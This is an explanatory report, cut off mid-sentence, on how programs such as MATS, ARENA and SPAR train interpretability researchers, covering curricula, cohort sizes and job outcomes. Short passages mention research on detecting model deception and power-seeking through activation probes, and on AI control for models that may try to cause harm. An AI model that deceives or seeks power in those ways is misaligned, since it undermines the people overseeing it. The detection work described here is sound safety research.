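# How fellowships and training programs produce interpretability researchers

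## What the programs are and how people enter interpretability

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than written by engineers. Nobody can read the model's rules directly from these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the specific internal features and computations behind a given behaviour.

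Since late 2021, a small group of courses and fellowships has become a main route into interpretability research. MATS, which started as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, pairs fellows with established researchers for several months of full-time research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches methods in a few weeks. SPAR matches beginners with part-time projects, and companies such as Anthropic run their own fellowships. Most of these programs train people for AI safety in general, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, with interpretability as one subject among several. Their published figures therefore rarely count interpretability researchers separately.

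### What an interpretability researcher does

A typical small question is how a language model completes a repeated name. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text and "Neel" appears again, they reliably predict "Nanda". Neel Nanda, who was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team by 2025, explained the mechanism in a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

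Transformers, the networks behind current language models, move information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query (a description of the information to look for), a key (a description of the information available there) and a value (the information itself). The head then copies values from the positions whose keys best match the query. Suppose a text contains "Neel Nanda" and later repeats "Neel". Predicting "Nanda" again takes two steps, because a key computed from "Nanda" alone contains no information about the word before it. First, a head in an early layer copies a record of the previous token to each position, which marks "Nanda" as preceded by "Neel". Then, at the second "Neel", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches its query to that mark and raises the probability of "Nanda" as the next token.

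To find an induction head, a researcher can feed the model a string of random tokens and then repeat the string. Memorised phrases don't help the model predict random text, so a head that concentrates on the token after the current token's earlier occurrence stands out. The researcher then switches the head off, or overwrites its output with the output from a different text (a technique called activation patching), to see whether the prediction depends on it. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic first found induction heads in a two-layer toy model, and he later saw them in a model with 70 billion parameters.

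Everything in that account is a vector or a matrix, so Nanda and Smith put linear algebra first in an early guide to the core skills. Researchers run the experiments in Python, usually with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, because they have to record and change numbers in the middle of a computation. Neel Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) suggests an exercise that uses both skills. The learner averages a small model's internal activations over 32 happy prompts and over 32 sad ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The learner then adds the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes and measures whether the text gets happier.

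Experimental judgement is harder to teach. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, traced how a small language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When its researchers removed the influence of the attention heads mainly responsible, the model still did the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. A beginner could easily have concluded that the first set of heads had never mattered.

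Nanda's guide sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for knowing when to drop a project, and months for coming up with good ideas. Tutorials can teach the skills with fast feedback. For the slower ones, he recommends learning to imitate a mentor's choices. This difference partly explains why there are both taught courses and mentored fellowships.

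The meaning of the term has also changed, which affects any count of researchers. In 2023 Nanda defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering the algorithm that a network has learned. By 2025 he thought complete reverse engineering was close to hopeless, and his working definition included any attempt to understand a model through its internals. Someone who trains a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect lies fits the second definition better than the first.

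### Why degrees did not supply the researchers

In 2021 the field was too small to have a curriculum. The Inside View's interview put it at about five people when Nanda was drawn in, and 30 to 50 by 2023. Those figures are guesses made in conversation, but the publication record is consistent with them. Anthropic's first two papers on the inner workings of transformers, which introduced induction heads, came out in late 2021 and early 2022. Students who graduated in summer 2021 did so before this basic reading existed, and probably very few universities had anyone who could supervise work in the field.

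Degrees did provide relevant background. Anthropic's interpretability team said in a recruiting thread that most of its members had earlier careers in fields such as physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience and software engineering. But Chris Olah, who led the early work, has no undergraduate degree. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), he recalled that the adults around him became supportive only once he had $100,000 from an outside organization to work on his own projects.

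A capable physicist or programmer still lacked the method and someone to learn it from. The founders of MATS made roughly this argument about the whole field of AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), many potential researchers stayed out because they knew no mentors, had no peers to discuss research with, or could not afford the financial risk. The post was a recruiting notice and offered no data for this. It also did not discuss the demand for researchers, which limits entry even for well-trained people because a field of a few small groups has few jobs.

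### The first bootcamps and the first MATS rounds

Redwood Research ran the earliest of the bootcamps, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, the call for applicants from Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, described a three-week program for about 20 people, from January 3 to 22, 2022, with all expenses covered. That May, Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* reported that 28 people had taken part. MLAB taught machine-learning engineering and was not specifically an interpretability course. Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, building small pieces of code to a set curriculum.

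Redwood hired three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work, so Redwood made offers to four of the roughly nine who could. That rate is high, but Redwood ran the course, and the jobs were in alignment research generally. For the second MLAB, due to start in mid-August 2022, Redwood planned about 40 places and expected to add more systematic material on transformer internals, because its staff had spent the intervening months working on that subject.

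REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, followed in the winter of 2022–23 and covered only interpretability. Redwood Research expected to take 30 to 50 people, most of them for December or January. After a week of training, they would investigate behaviours of language models in projects similar to Redwood's studies of induction heads and balanced parentheses. Redwood paid participants and wanted research results from them, but it also used the program to train people and find staff. It did not expect applicants to have interpretability experience. Experience in any empirical science counted in their favour, provided they could program and knew some linear algebra.

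MATS began at about the same time as MLAB but focused on alignment theory. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran a six-week trial in the autumn of 2021, with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Each participant finished by explaining and extending an existing piece of research, usually a forum post. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave the early program $195,000. Its support rose to $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

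That second cohort, in the summer of 2022, was already structured like the present fellowship. Applicants answered questions set by the mentors they hoped to work with, because the organisers considered mentors' time their scarcest resource. Those admitted read for some weeks and then did a two-week trial project, for which they received $6,000. Eight weeks of research in Berkeley followed, which paid another $16,000. MATS counts 31 fellows and 7 mentors in this cohort and calls it the first full-scale one.

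The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's (2022) call for the following winter lists Nanda as a mentor. That round had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's alumni profile *Wes Gurnee*. Some fellows ran their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability and linear algebra, so even people selected for a research fellowship were still learning the basics.

### Four kinds of program

Taught courses are the shortest programs. ARENA's seventh round, as announced by ARENA (2025), ran in person in London from January 5 to February 6, 2026, with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. ARENA has covered participants' costs. Participants leave with completed exercises and a small final project, but not normally a paper. Many go on to a research fellowship such as MATS, and some go directly to engineering jobs at safety organisations. ARENA's curriculum drew on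 two earlier courses, including Redwood's MLAB bootcamp, according to ARENA's report on its second round.

Part-time projects suit people who are still studying or employed. SPAR projects last about three months and are usually remote and unpaid. They end in a write-up or sometimes a paper, which participants can include in applications to full-time fellowships. Some doctoral students informally offer similar projects, with weekly meetings and computing time but no pay.

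Fellows in a mentored fellowship of this kind do research full-time. MATS (2026) described a 12-week program for summer 2026 with two milestones, a research plan and a poster presentation. The autumn round was scheduled for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. Interpretability fellows often aim to produce a paper. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), offered each pair of fellows an hour and a half of supervision a week while they wrote one. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension phase of 6 to 12 months. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS set extension funding at $7,680 a month for stipend and housing, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

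Company fellowships put fellows under the supervision of a possible future employer. According to a listing on Tangerine Feed, Anthropic's fellowship offers four months of full-time research in Berkeley or London with its staff as mentors, and the research areas include mechanistic interpretability. Fellows receive a stipend and normally aim to produce a public paper. Some then move into permanent jobs at the company, but the fellowship does not guarantee one.

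### Why the programs do not form a ladder

Some people move through these four steps in order, but many do not. Wes Gurnee was already a doctoral student at MIT when he worked under Nanda in the third MATS cohort. He then finished his doctorate and joined Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda started before any of these programs existed. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he took a degree at Cambridge, did several research internships, joined Anthropic to work with Olah and then went independent. He later joined DeepMind without a doctorate and took over its interpretability team within months, when the previous lead stepped down, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2025. Callum McDougall founded ARENA before working on interpretability at Anthropic and DeepMind.

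People also repeat stages or take two at once. One early participant left two chapters of ARENA unfinished because of commitments to MATS. According to Nanda's guide, participants in mentoring programs have included undergraduates, people with more than a year of interpretability research experience, and a few professors. He considers a doctorate and a fellowship partial substitutes because he thinks what matters in either is working with a better researcher. A fellowship can also help someone get hired, since the mentor often knows the people who are hiring, and they trust a reference from someone they know.

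This makes it hard to say what a program produced. Gurnee counts as a success in any tally of MATS alumni, but a doctoral student at MIT might well have reached Anthropic without the program. Tallies also differ in what they count. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, which includes policy staff and security engineers as well as interpretability researchers. A narrower question is therefore how many participants reach full-time interpretability jobs, by what date, and out of which starting group. The other question is what keeps that number down, and in particular whether the supply of mentors or the number of jobs limits it more.

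## ARENA and SPAR: learning the methods and doing a first project

ARENA teaches interpretability in one week of a five-week course on AI safety methods. SPAR gives beginners a research project and a mentor, but only some of its projects are about interpretability.

### ARENA's five weeks

ARENA runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that houses several AI safety organisations and training programs. Its eighth round lasted from May 25 to June 26, 2026, and ARENA's report on it gives one subject for each week:

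- Week 0, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks and PyTorch.
- Week 1 covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability.
- Week 2 covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and its use in training language models on human preferences.
- Week 3 covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Week 4 is for a small project, often the replication of a published paper, and for careers talks.

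A day at ARENA begins with a lecture at ten and ends at six. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a critique by a former participant and teaching assistant, puts the working time at 5.5 to 6.5 hours. Participants spend most of it programming in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. They fill in a short form every evening, and an algorithm uses their answers about that day's partner to choose later pairs.

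Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. They need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, according to ARENA's call for applications to its ninth round, scheduled for October 5 to November 6, 2026. Those admitted get about eight hours of preparatory exercises. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but offers no stipend. A reader commenting on ARENA's report on the fourth round cited an Open Philanthropy grant of £245,895 for that round, which would come to about £7,500 for each of the 33 participants.

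### The interpretability exercises

Participants start by building a transformer. They code a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and generate text with it. The later exercises are then easier to follow because participants have already written every component they examine.

They then learn TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs, and use it to find induction heads, the components that complete a repeated name. The work is slow for a newcomer. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* is a learner's account of a similar exercise, which took about eight hours, mostly spent on ARENA's material.

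In the exercises on superposition, participants learn why single neurons are often hard to interpret. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it represents them as overlapping directions and few of them are active at once. Participants train very small networks to see this happen.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate those overlapping features. It learns to approximate each activation vector *x* using a few directions from a large dictionary: *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant vector, the *d*s are the directions and the *f*s are their weights, most of which are zero. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of too many directions. Researchers then try to work out what a direction represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

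### Indirect object identification, step by step

In the exercise on indirect object identification, participants combine several of these skills to replicate Redwood Research's study of how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Participants first measure how well the model does by subtracting its logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary", the right name. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A large positive difference means the model rates "Mary" as much more likely than "John".

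Next they write a corrupted prompt that differs in one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the difference should turn negative. They run the model on both prompts and save its activations from the original one. Then they run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of a single component with the value saved from the original. This is activation patching, and its result fits in one formula:

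recovery = (patched difference − corrupted difference) ÷ (original difference − corrupted difference)

A recovery near 0 means that restoring this component made no difference to the answer, while a recovery near 1 means that restoring it alone brought back "Mary".

Participants repeat the measurement for every layer and every position in the sentence. In the early layers, the important position is the second "John", where the two prompts differ. In the late layers, it is the final word, where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads in the middle layers must therefore carry the information from one position to the other.

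Participants then patch one head at a time to separate the heads by function. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and those later heads copy the remaining name into the prediction. To check which heads pass information to which, participants use path patching, which changes only what one head receives from another. ARENA suggests applying the same method to a different behaviour as a final project.

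### What ARENA added in 2026

Callum McDougall wrote most of the new exercises and announced them in *New ARENA material* in early 2026. Each set takes a day or two, and three of the sets are in the interpretability chapter.

Linear probes are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In the simplest version, a researcher subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts. The researcher then uses a new statement's position along the resulting direction to guess whether the model represents it as true. ARENA's participants replicate Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's paper on true and false statements, then Apollo Research's work on detecting deception. An important limit of probes is that they can find information the model never uses.

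An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Participants write the code that inserts the activations into the oracle's computation. They also use oracles to study models that behave badly after additional training on narrow data.

Attribution graphs show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Participants calculate the strength of each connection from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one feature would alter another. They then prune the weak connections so that a person can read the graph. They build all of this from scratch before switching to an existing library. To make room, McDougall split the long chapter on sparse autoencoders into one part on single autoencoders and another on circuits made from their features.

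ARENA also added a chapter called Alignment Science, parts of which use interpretability methods. In one set of exercises, participants resample parts of a model's written reasoning to find the steps that determine its answer, then trace those steps in its attention patterns. In another, they find directions in the activations that correspond to character traits and use them to change or stabilise the model's behaviour.

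McDougall's rule is that topics in the interpretability chapter should be active areas of research. *How ARENA course material gets made* gives causal tracing as an example of an influential idea he left out for this reason. The same rule explains much of the 2026 expansion, which followed a change of direction in the field.

ARENA used to discourage coding assistants because participants learned from writing out details such as the matrix multiplications inside attention. McDougall now leans towards letting more people move faster with language models and choose which exercises to complete by hand. He thinks the course still offers things that participants wouldn't get from a coding agent and a paper, including tested code and practice in doubting results. In one exercise, participants get a failed steering experiment and have to find out why it failed.

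### Five rounds in figures

The jobs in this table are in AI safety as a whole, and ARENA does not report how many were in interpretability. The skill ratings cover only mechanistic interpretability, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Round | Dates | Applications | Participants | Self-rated interpretability skill, before and after | Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
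| ARENA 4.0 | Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | no comparable rating | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0 | Apr–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 8, most of them offered before the course |
| ARENA 6.0 | Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | none reported; 4 people in hiring processes |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 started, 26 finished | 3.7 to 6.4 | 6, all offered before the course |

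Some of these numbers differ between or within reports. ARENA later put applications for the fifth round at about 330. The sixth-round report also gives a starting rating of 3.4, probably left over from the previous report, because the other starting ratings in the same passage match that report. For the eighth round, ARENA's summary lists 30 offers, but a later passage lists 35 people selected, eight of whom could not come, which fits the 27 who started. The final interpretability rating for that round is 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the section on the interpretability week.

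Applications to ARENA rose by about half between the seventh and eighth rounds, but the number of places stayed near 30. If the figure of 35 people selected is right, about 6% of applicants to the eighth round got in. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level program. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth round, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships.

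### What the surveys leave open

Participants rate their own skill, and ARENA does not publish results from a final test. People's standards can change as they learn. Someone who has read a little about attention heads might first rate herself 5, realise after a week of exercises that 2 would have been more accurate, and then rate herself 6. Her recorded gain is then one point instead of four. Some participants in the sixth round said their ratings had understated their progress for this reason.

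ARENA has since asked people how accurate their first ratings were. In the seventh round, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and been about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. These answers suggest that the first ratings weren't skewed far in either direction, but the answers are self-assessments too.

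Ratings for particular tasks ended higher than the general rating. In the eighth round, confidence in identifying a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9, and confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2. Participants had just done these tasks with instructions and help available. It is harder to know whether they could find an unknown circuit in an unfamiliar model, which is closer to what an employer would want to know.

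The scores also don't reliably show which round taught interpretability best. The eighth round ended with a lower score than the seventh, but it had different participants, more new material and a larger share of academics. The fourth round used a different scale. Its participants rated their confidence in three interpretability tasks at 5.64 out of 7 at the end, and ARENA published no starting score.

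Participants also estimate how long they would have needed to learn the interpretability week's material alone. The average was 3.7 weeks in the fourth round, 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA doesn't explain the decline, but AI assistants may have made self-study faster. One participant in the eighth round thought speed didn't matter, because the course mainly provided the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

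The job figures are even weaker evidence of the course's effect. The six people with jobs after the eighth round would have had them anyway. Six others were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was because they were at ARENA. Another eight were applying, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. The survey closed on the last day of the course, before most of them could have heard back.

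A comparison with similar people who did not attend would be more informative. James Hindmarch, who leads the program, wrote in a discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA had looked at applicants near the admission threshold and found that attendance had an effect. The analysis is unpublished. He added that the effect could come from having the course's name on an application rather than from what people learned there.

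### Complaints about pace and content

Interpretability was the favourite part of the course for 15 of 29 participants in the seventh round and for 9 of 26 in the eighth. It also drew the clearest complaints about pace. Several people in the eighth round found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some said that they and others got through only about half of the intended material.

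Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists 12 exercise sets in the interpretability chapter, and many of them take a full day or more. Before the expansion, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, participants had five or six large notebooks to choose from in the last three days of the week, and one participant worked on two. Two people from the same cohort can therefore leave with experience of quite different methods.

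Participants in the sixth round asked for two weeks of interpretability, but ARENA kept the course at five weeks. After the eighth round, it instead proposed bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and afternoon drop-in sessions on the hardest days.

One participant in the eighth round wanted the opposite change and asked whether ARENA should put less weight on mechanistic interpretability, given what employers now prioritise. ARENA replied that it was considering how to improve the interpretability week, but did not promise to shorten it. The ninth round kept the week but broadened it. The call for applicants lists steering vectors, linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", an approach that judges methods by how useful they are on concrete problems. It does not list sparse autoencoders, and describes part of the week as closer to alignment science than to interpretability.

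*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* goes further and questions the exercises themselves. It was written by someone who had taken part in or taught on many such programs and was by then a research manager at MATS. ARENA's exercises are small and come with tests that show whether the answer is right, whereas a researcher has to choose the question, design the experiment and decide whether to believe the result. The proposal would replace the taught weeks with four one-week research projects and require participants to know ARENA's notebooks before they enter.

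It also argues that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programs. Many participants have already done safety research. At least four people went from ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford, to selective fellowships, but the author suspects that all four had a good chance of getting in anyway. Hindmarch replied that their success could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. Either could be true, because nobody knows how those four would have done without ARBOx.

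Hindmarch agreed that research projects might teach more to people who already knew the material. But he objected that few people manage to work through the notebooks alone, so requiring this for entry would leave the program short of applicants. He also pointed out that many programs already offer research and relatively few teach the methods. A member of the ARBOx staff made a similar case for adding weeks of research after a taught course instead of replacing the course with them.

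A former participant who had since completed MATS agreed more with the critique. They thought the most valuable material would fit into a week and that solving set problems had done little to improve their later research. For them, the lasting benefits were confidence, friendships and contact with working researchers. Coding agents strengthen this argument, since they can now handle many of the details that the notebooks teach. But researchers still need to recognise misleading results, and some of the newer exercises give them practice at this.

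### How SPAR works

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, starts people on a research question instead of a syllabus. Mentors propose projects and review applications, in which applicants name the projects they prefer. The work is remote and lasts three months, but can be extended. Mentees usually work 5 to 20 hours a week, or about 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks. Those who work the most hours spend more time on one project than ARENA's participants spend on the whole course.

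SPAR mentors can commit between 2 and 10 hours a week. The program looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so a mentor may be only a few years ahead of the mentees. Mentors get help with their own research and practice in supervising. Projects generally do not require mentees to have research experience, and SPAR says many successful mentees had none.

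One possible first interpretability project on SPAR's spring 2026 list is by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley. Mentees would look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to deception and power-seeking, then use those directions to detect and stop harmful actions before the model carries them out. SPAR lists the project under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

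Mentees present their results at an online Demo Day. The December 2025 event had poster sessions, short talks and a careers fair. SPAR expected organisations including MATS and the AI evaluation group METR at the fair. Some mentees later join MATS.

### SPAR's growth and its share of interpretability

SPAR began as a program for students, organised by groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Its first wave had 18 projects, mostly in alignment research, according to SPAR's early call for advisers. The nonprofit Kairos now runs it, and the number of projects has grown quickly:

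- SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025.
- For autumn 2025 SPAR advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees. Kairos later counted 309 mentees in 55 countries.
- For spring 2026 it advertised more than 130, and its website listed 137.

In *SPAR Spring 2026*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) called this round the program's largest so far. Only 18 of the 137 projects on the website, about 13%, were in mechanistic interpretability, compared with about 58 in alignment, evaluations and control and about 45 in policy and governance. The categories add up to 166 because some projects, such as Song and Sun's, count in more than one. The share devoted purely to interpretability was therefore probably smaller than 13%.

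The number of mentees has to be estimated from these project counts. The autumn 2025 round had nearly four mentees per project, and according to a 2026 Kairos job advert, a round has more than 400 mentees, or about three for each of the 137 projects. If interpretability projects were of typical size, they had roughly 50 to 70 mentees in total in spring 2026, about twice the size of an ARENA cohort. With three or four mentees, a mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week may have little more than half an hour for each, unless they meet as a group.

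SPAR's next round was planned for autumn 2026. When Kairos announced that it had raised $50 million, it reported 6,000 applications, apparently for that round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. With around 400 places, that would be about 15 applications per place. Demand has grown much faster than intake at both SPAR and ARENA.

There is less data on outcomes. Kairos reports more than 800 people supported through SPAR and more than 50 publications, some of them at the leading machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. It also says that SPAR projects have led to full-time job offers, but not how many. None of these figures is broken down by field, so interpretability is counted together with policy and security. It is hard to work out a success rate from the publication count, because several mentees can share a paper and one project can produce more than one. The 309 mentees in the autumn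 2025 round also include any who did not finish.

### Other part-time programs

AI Safety Camp participants also join projects of about three months under a project lead. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* describes leading one of these projects and finding it difficult to supervise others for that long. Like SPAR, the camp lets relatively junior researchers practise mentoring, but the quality of a participant's experience depends heavily on who leads the project.

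TARA teaches ARENA's curriculum part-time. Over 14 weeks, participants in cities across Asia, Australia and New Zealand meet on Saturdays and study on their own during the week, then finish with a project. TARA also tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates for a year, a period that ARENA's end-of-course surveys don't cover. Nine of them had obtained a fellowship or a job in AI safety. But the group is small, graduates with good news may have been easier to reach, and a fellowship is often another stage of training.

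## MATS cohorts and the changing share of interpretability

Unlike the shorter courses and part-time projects, MATS offers about three months of full-time research under an established researcher, often followed by a longer extension. Its summer cohort roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026. During those years MATS also decided to give interpretability a smaller share of its places, so the program's overall growth doesn't show how many interpretability researchers it trains.

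### A fellowship from start to finish

Applicants choose one or more of seven broad research areas, called tracks, and then apply to individual streams. MATS puts interpretability in the Empirical track with several other subjects, including evaluations and AI control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm).

Fellows in the "megastream", the largest stream of summer 2026, began with a pitch session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. From the second week they worked on one project, usually with the person who had pitched it as their main mentor.

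Other mentors give fellows more say in their research. Rocket, Gil and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort and found that about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter chose one from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were in between.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages between meetings. Arthur Conmy, whose stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, holds a weekly one-hour group meeting and often arranges extra calls. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual.

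In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours a week of contact with their mentor. Some had much less. One remote fellow met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, mostly to give updates, and got almost no help with the project between meetings.

Most fellows also meet a research manager every week. The manager asks how the project is going, what is holding it up and whether the fellow has feedback for the mentor, then passes on a summary. MATS introduced this system with its winter 2023–24 cohort. Before that, fellows had to ask for support themselves, and some were reluctant to admit problems to a mentor who would later assess them. The median fellow in that cohort estimated that research management had helped them get 10% more done.

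About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. In winter 2023–24, they had to describe a risk from AI, explain how their research could reduce it, and set out the planned work. An interpretability fellow therefore had to explain why understanding a particular mechanism would help, as well as how to find it. MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100.

The program ends with a symposium. Fellows used to give ten-minute talks, but larger cohorts have made these harder to fit in. According to MATS, the summer 2025 symposium had ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects.

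The extension phase starts about two weeks later. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program, because most continue for at least six months. Many projects that begin in the main program therefore become papers only during the extension.

### Current length, stipend and computing budget

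The next cohort will run for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, along with housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical streams, which include interpretability, can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and other fellows up to $8,000. Monthly funding for the extension remains $7,680, plus computing.

These terms are more generous than those offered a few months earlier. Fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for the 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing. The new stipend totals $19,200, and the new computing limit for technical fellows totals about $48,000. However, MATS advertises a computing budget of $24,000 for the winter program, which matches the lower limit of $8,000 a month.

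### Cohort sizes

The table shows the cohorts after winter 2022–23, when MATS had 58 fellows. The figures for fellows and mentors cover all research areas, and only the last column is about interpretability.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | about 20% of final projects (mechanistic interpretability only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 44% of fellows' research |
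| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 35% planned |
| Winter 2025 | about 80 | about 40 | reduced, but no percentage given |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | not given |
| Winter 2026 | not given | not given | not given |
| Summer 2026 | 108 to 120 | 100 | not given |
| Autumn 2026 | not given | not given | not given |

MATS has given different figures for two of these entries. For winter 2023–24, it usually counts 20 mentors but has also referred to 23, of whom 7 were returning and 16 were new. For summer 2026, it announced 120 fellows, but *Stream–applicant matching*, a MATS analysis of that round's admissions, counts about 120 offers and 108 acceptances. The number who took part was probably closer to 108.

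MATS's *Winter 2026* and *Autumn 2026* pages give no headcounts. MATS's total of 631 participants since 2021 isn't enough to work out the size of the winter cohort, because it is unclear whether the total includes the summer 2026 cohort or counts repeat participants only once.

Funding limited the size of earlier cohorts. After summer 2023, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour because many alumni said they would have come for less. This allowed it to take about 18 more fellows in winter 2023–24 than it could have afforded at the old rate. The autumn 2026 cohort was the first in that season and part of a plan to run three cohorts a year, so annual intake can grow even if individual cohorts don't.

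The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 and just over one in summer 2026, probably in part because several mentors now often share a stream or project. The number of interpretability mentors is therefore a poor guide to the number of interpretability fellows.

### Why MATS reduced interpretability's share

About a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability. Six months later, interpretability in the broad sense was the subject of 52% of the symposium presentations and filled the first day. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the presentations, nearly twice its share of the summer projects.

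A third figure for the same winter, 44%, is based on fellows' research rather than their presentations, so it is the most useful of the three for estimating how many fellows worked on interpretability. It implies about 28 of the cohort's 63 fellows (63 × 0.44). Nanda supervised ten fellows that winter, who may have made up more than a third of the interpretability total. One mentor's decision about how many fellows to take could therefore noticeably change interpretability's share of the program.

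MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. It planned to reduce its share and to support more work on evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight (research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are). It reasoned that a training program should spread its places across several approaches to AI safety because nobody knows which will work. MATS was also large enough to influence the field, with about 60 fellows at a time when it estimated that there were some 500 technical AI safety researchers in total.

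In the discussion of *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a reader who worked in AI policy argued that MATS gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. MATS had defended the cohort's interest in jobs at large AI companies partly by pointing to the research that fellows were already doing. The reader replied that MATS chose the mentors and the fellows, so it was partly responsible for those interests. The reader also thought AI companies could attract technical staff more easily than governments.

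There is also a reasonable case against the cut. Interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and prospective mentors, so reducing its share meant turning away people in the area where MATS had the most choice. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a DeepMind employee, also named Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Apollo Research and several academic groups as places where interpretability fellows could continue their work. He was defending fellows' career preferences rather than objecting to the cut, but his point makes it harder to argue that the program was training people for work that didn't exist.

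How much MATS lost by cutting interpretability depends on what was limiting the program. In winter 2023–24, MATS didn't have enough money to admit all the fellows its mentors wanted, so each interpretability place used funds that could have paid for another subject. When planning summer 2024, MATS said that funding was no longer the constraint. Turning away a good interpretability mentor would then help another subject only if that subject had a suitable mentor available, and governance often didn't. MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later contacted 25, and seven expressed interest. The stronger argument for the cut is the concern about pushing the whole field in one direction, which applies regardless of funding.

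### Did the number of interpretability fellows fall?

When interpretability's share of the cohort shrinks, the number of interpretability fellows still rises if the cohort grows by a larger factor.

This is probably what happened in summer 2024. MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research, but the cohort grew from 63 to about 90:

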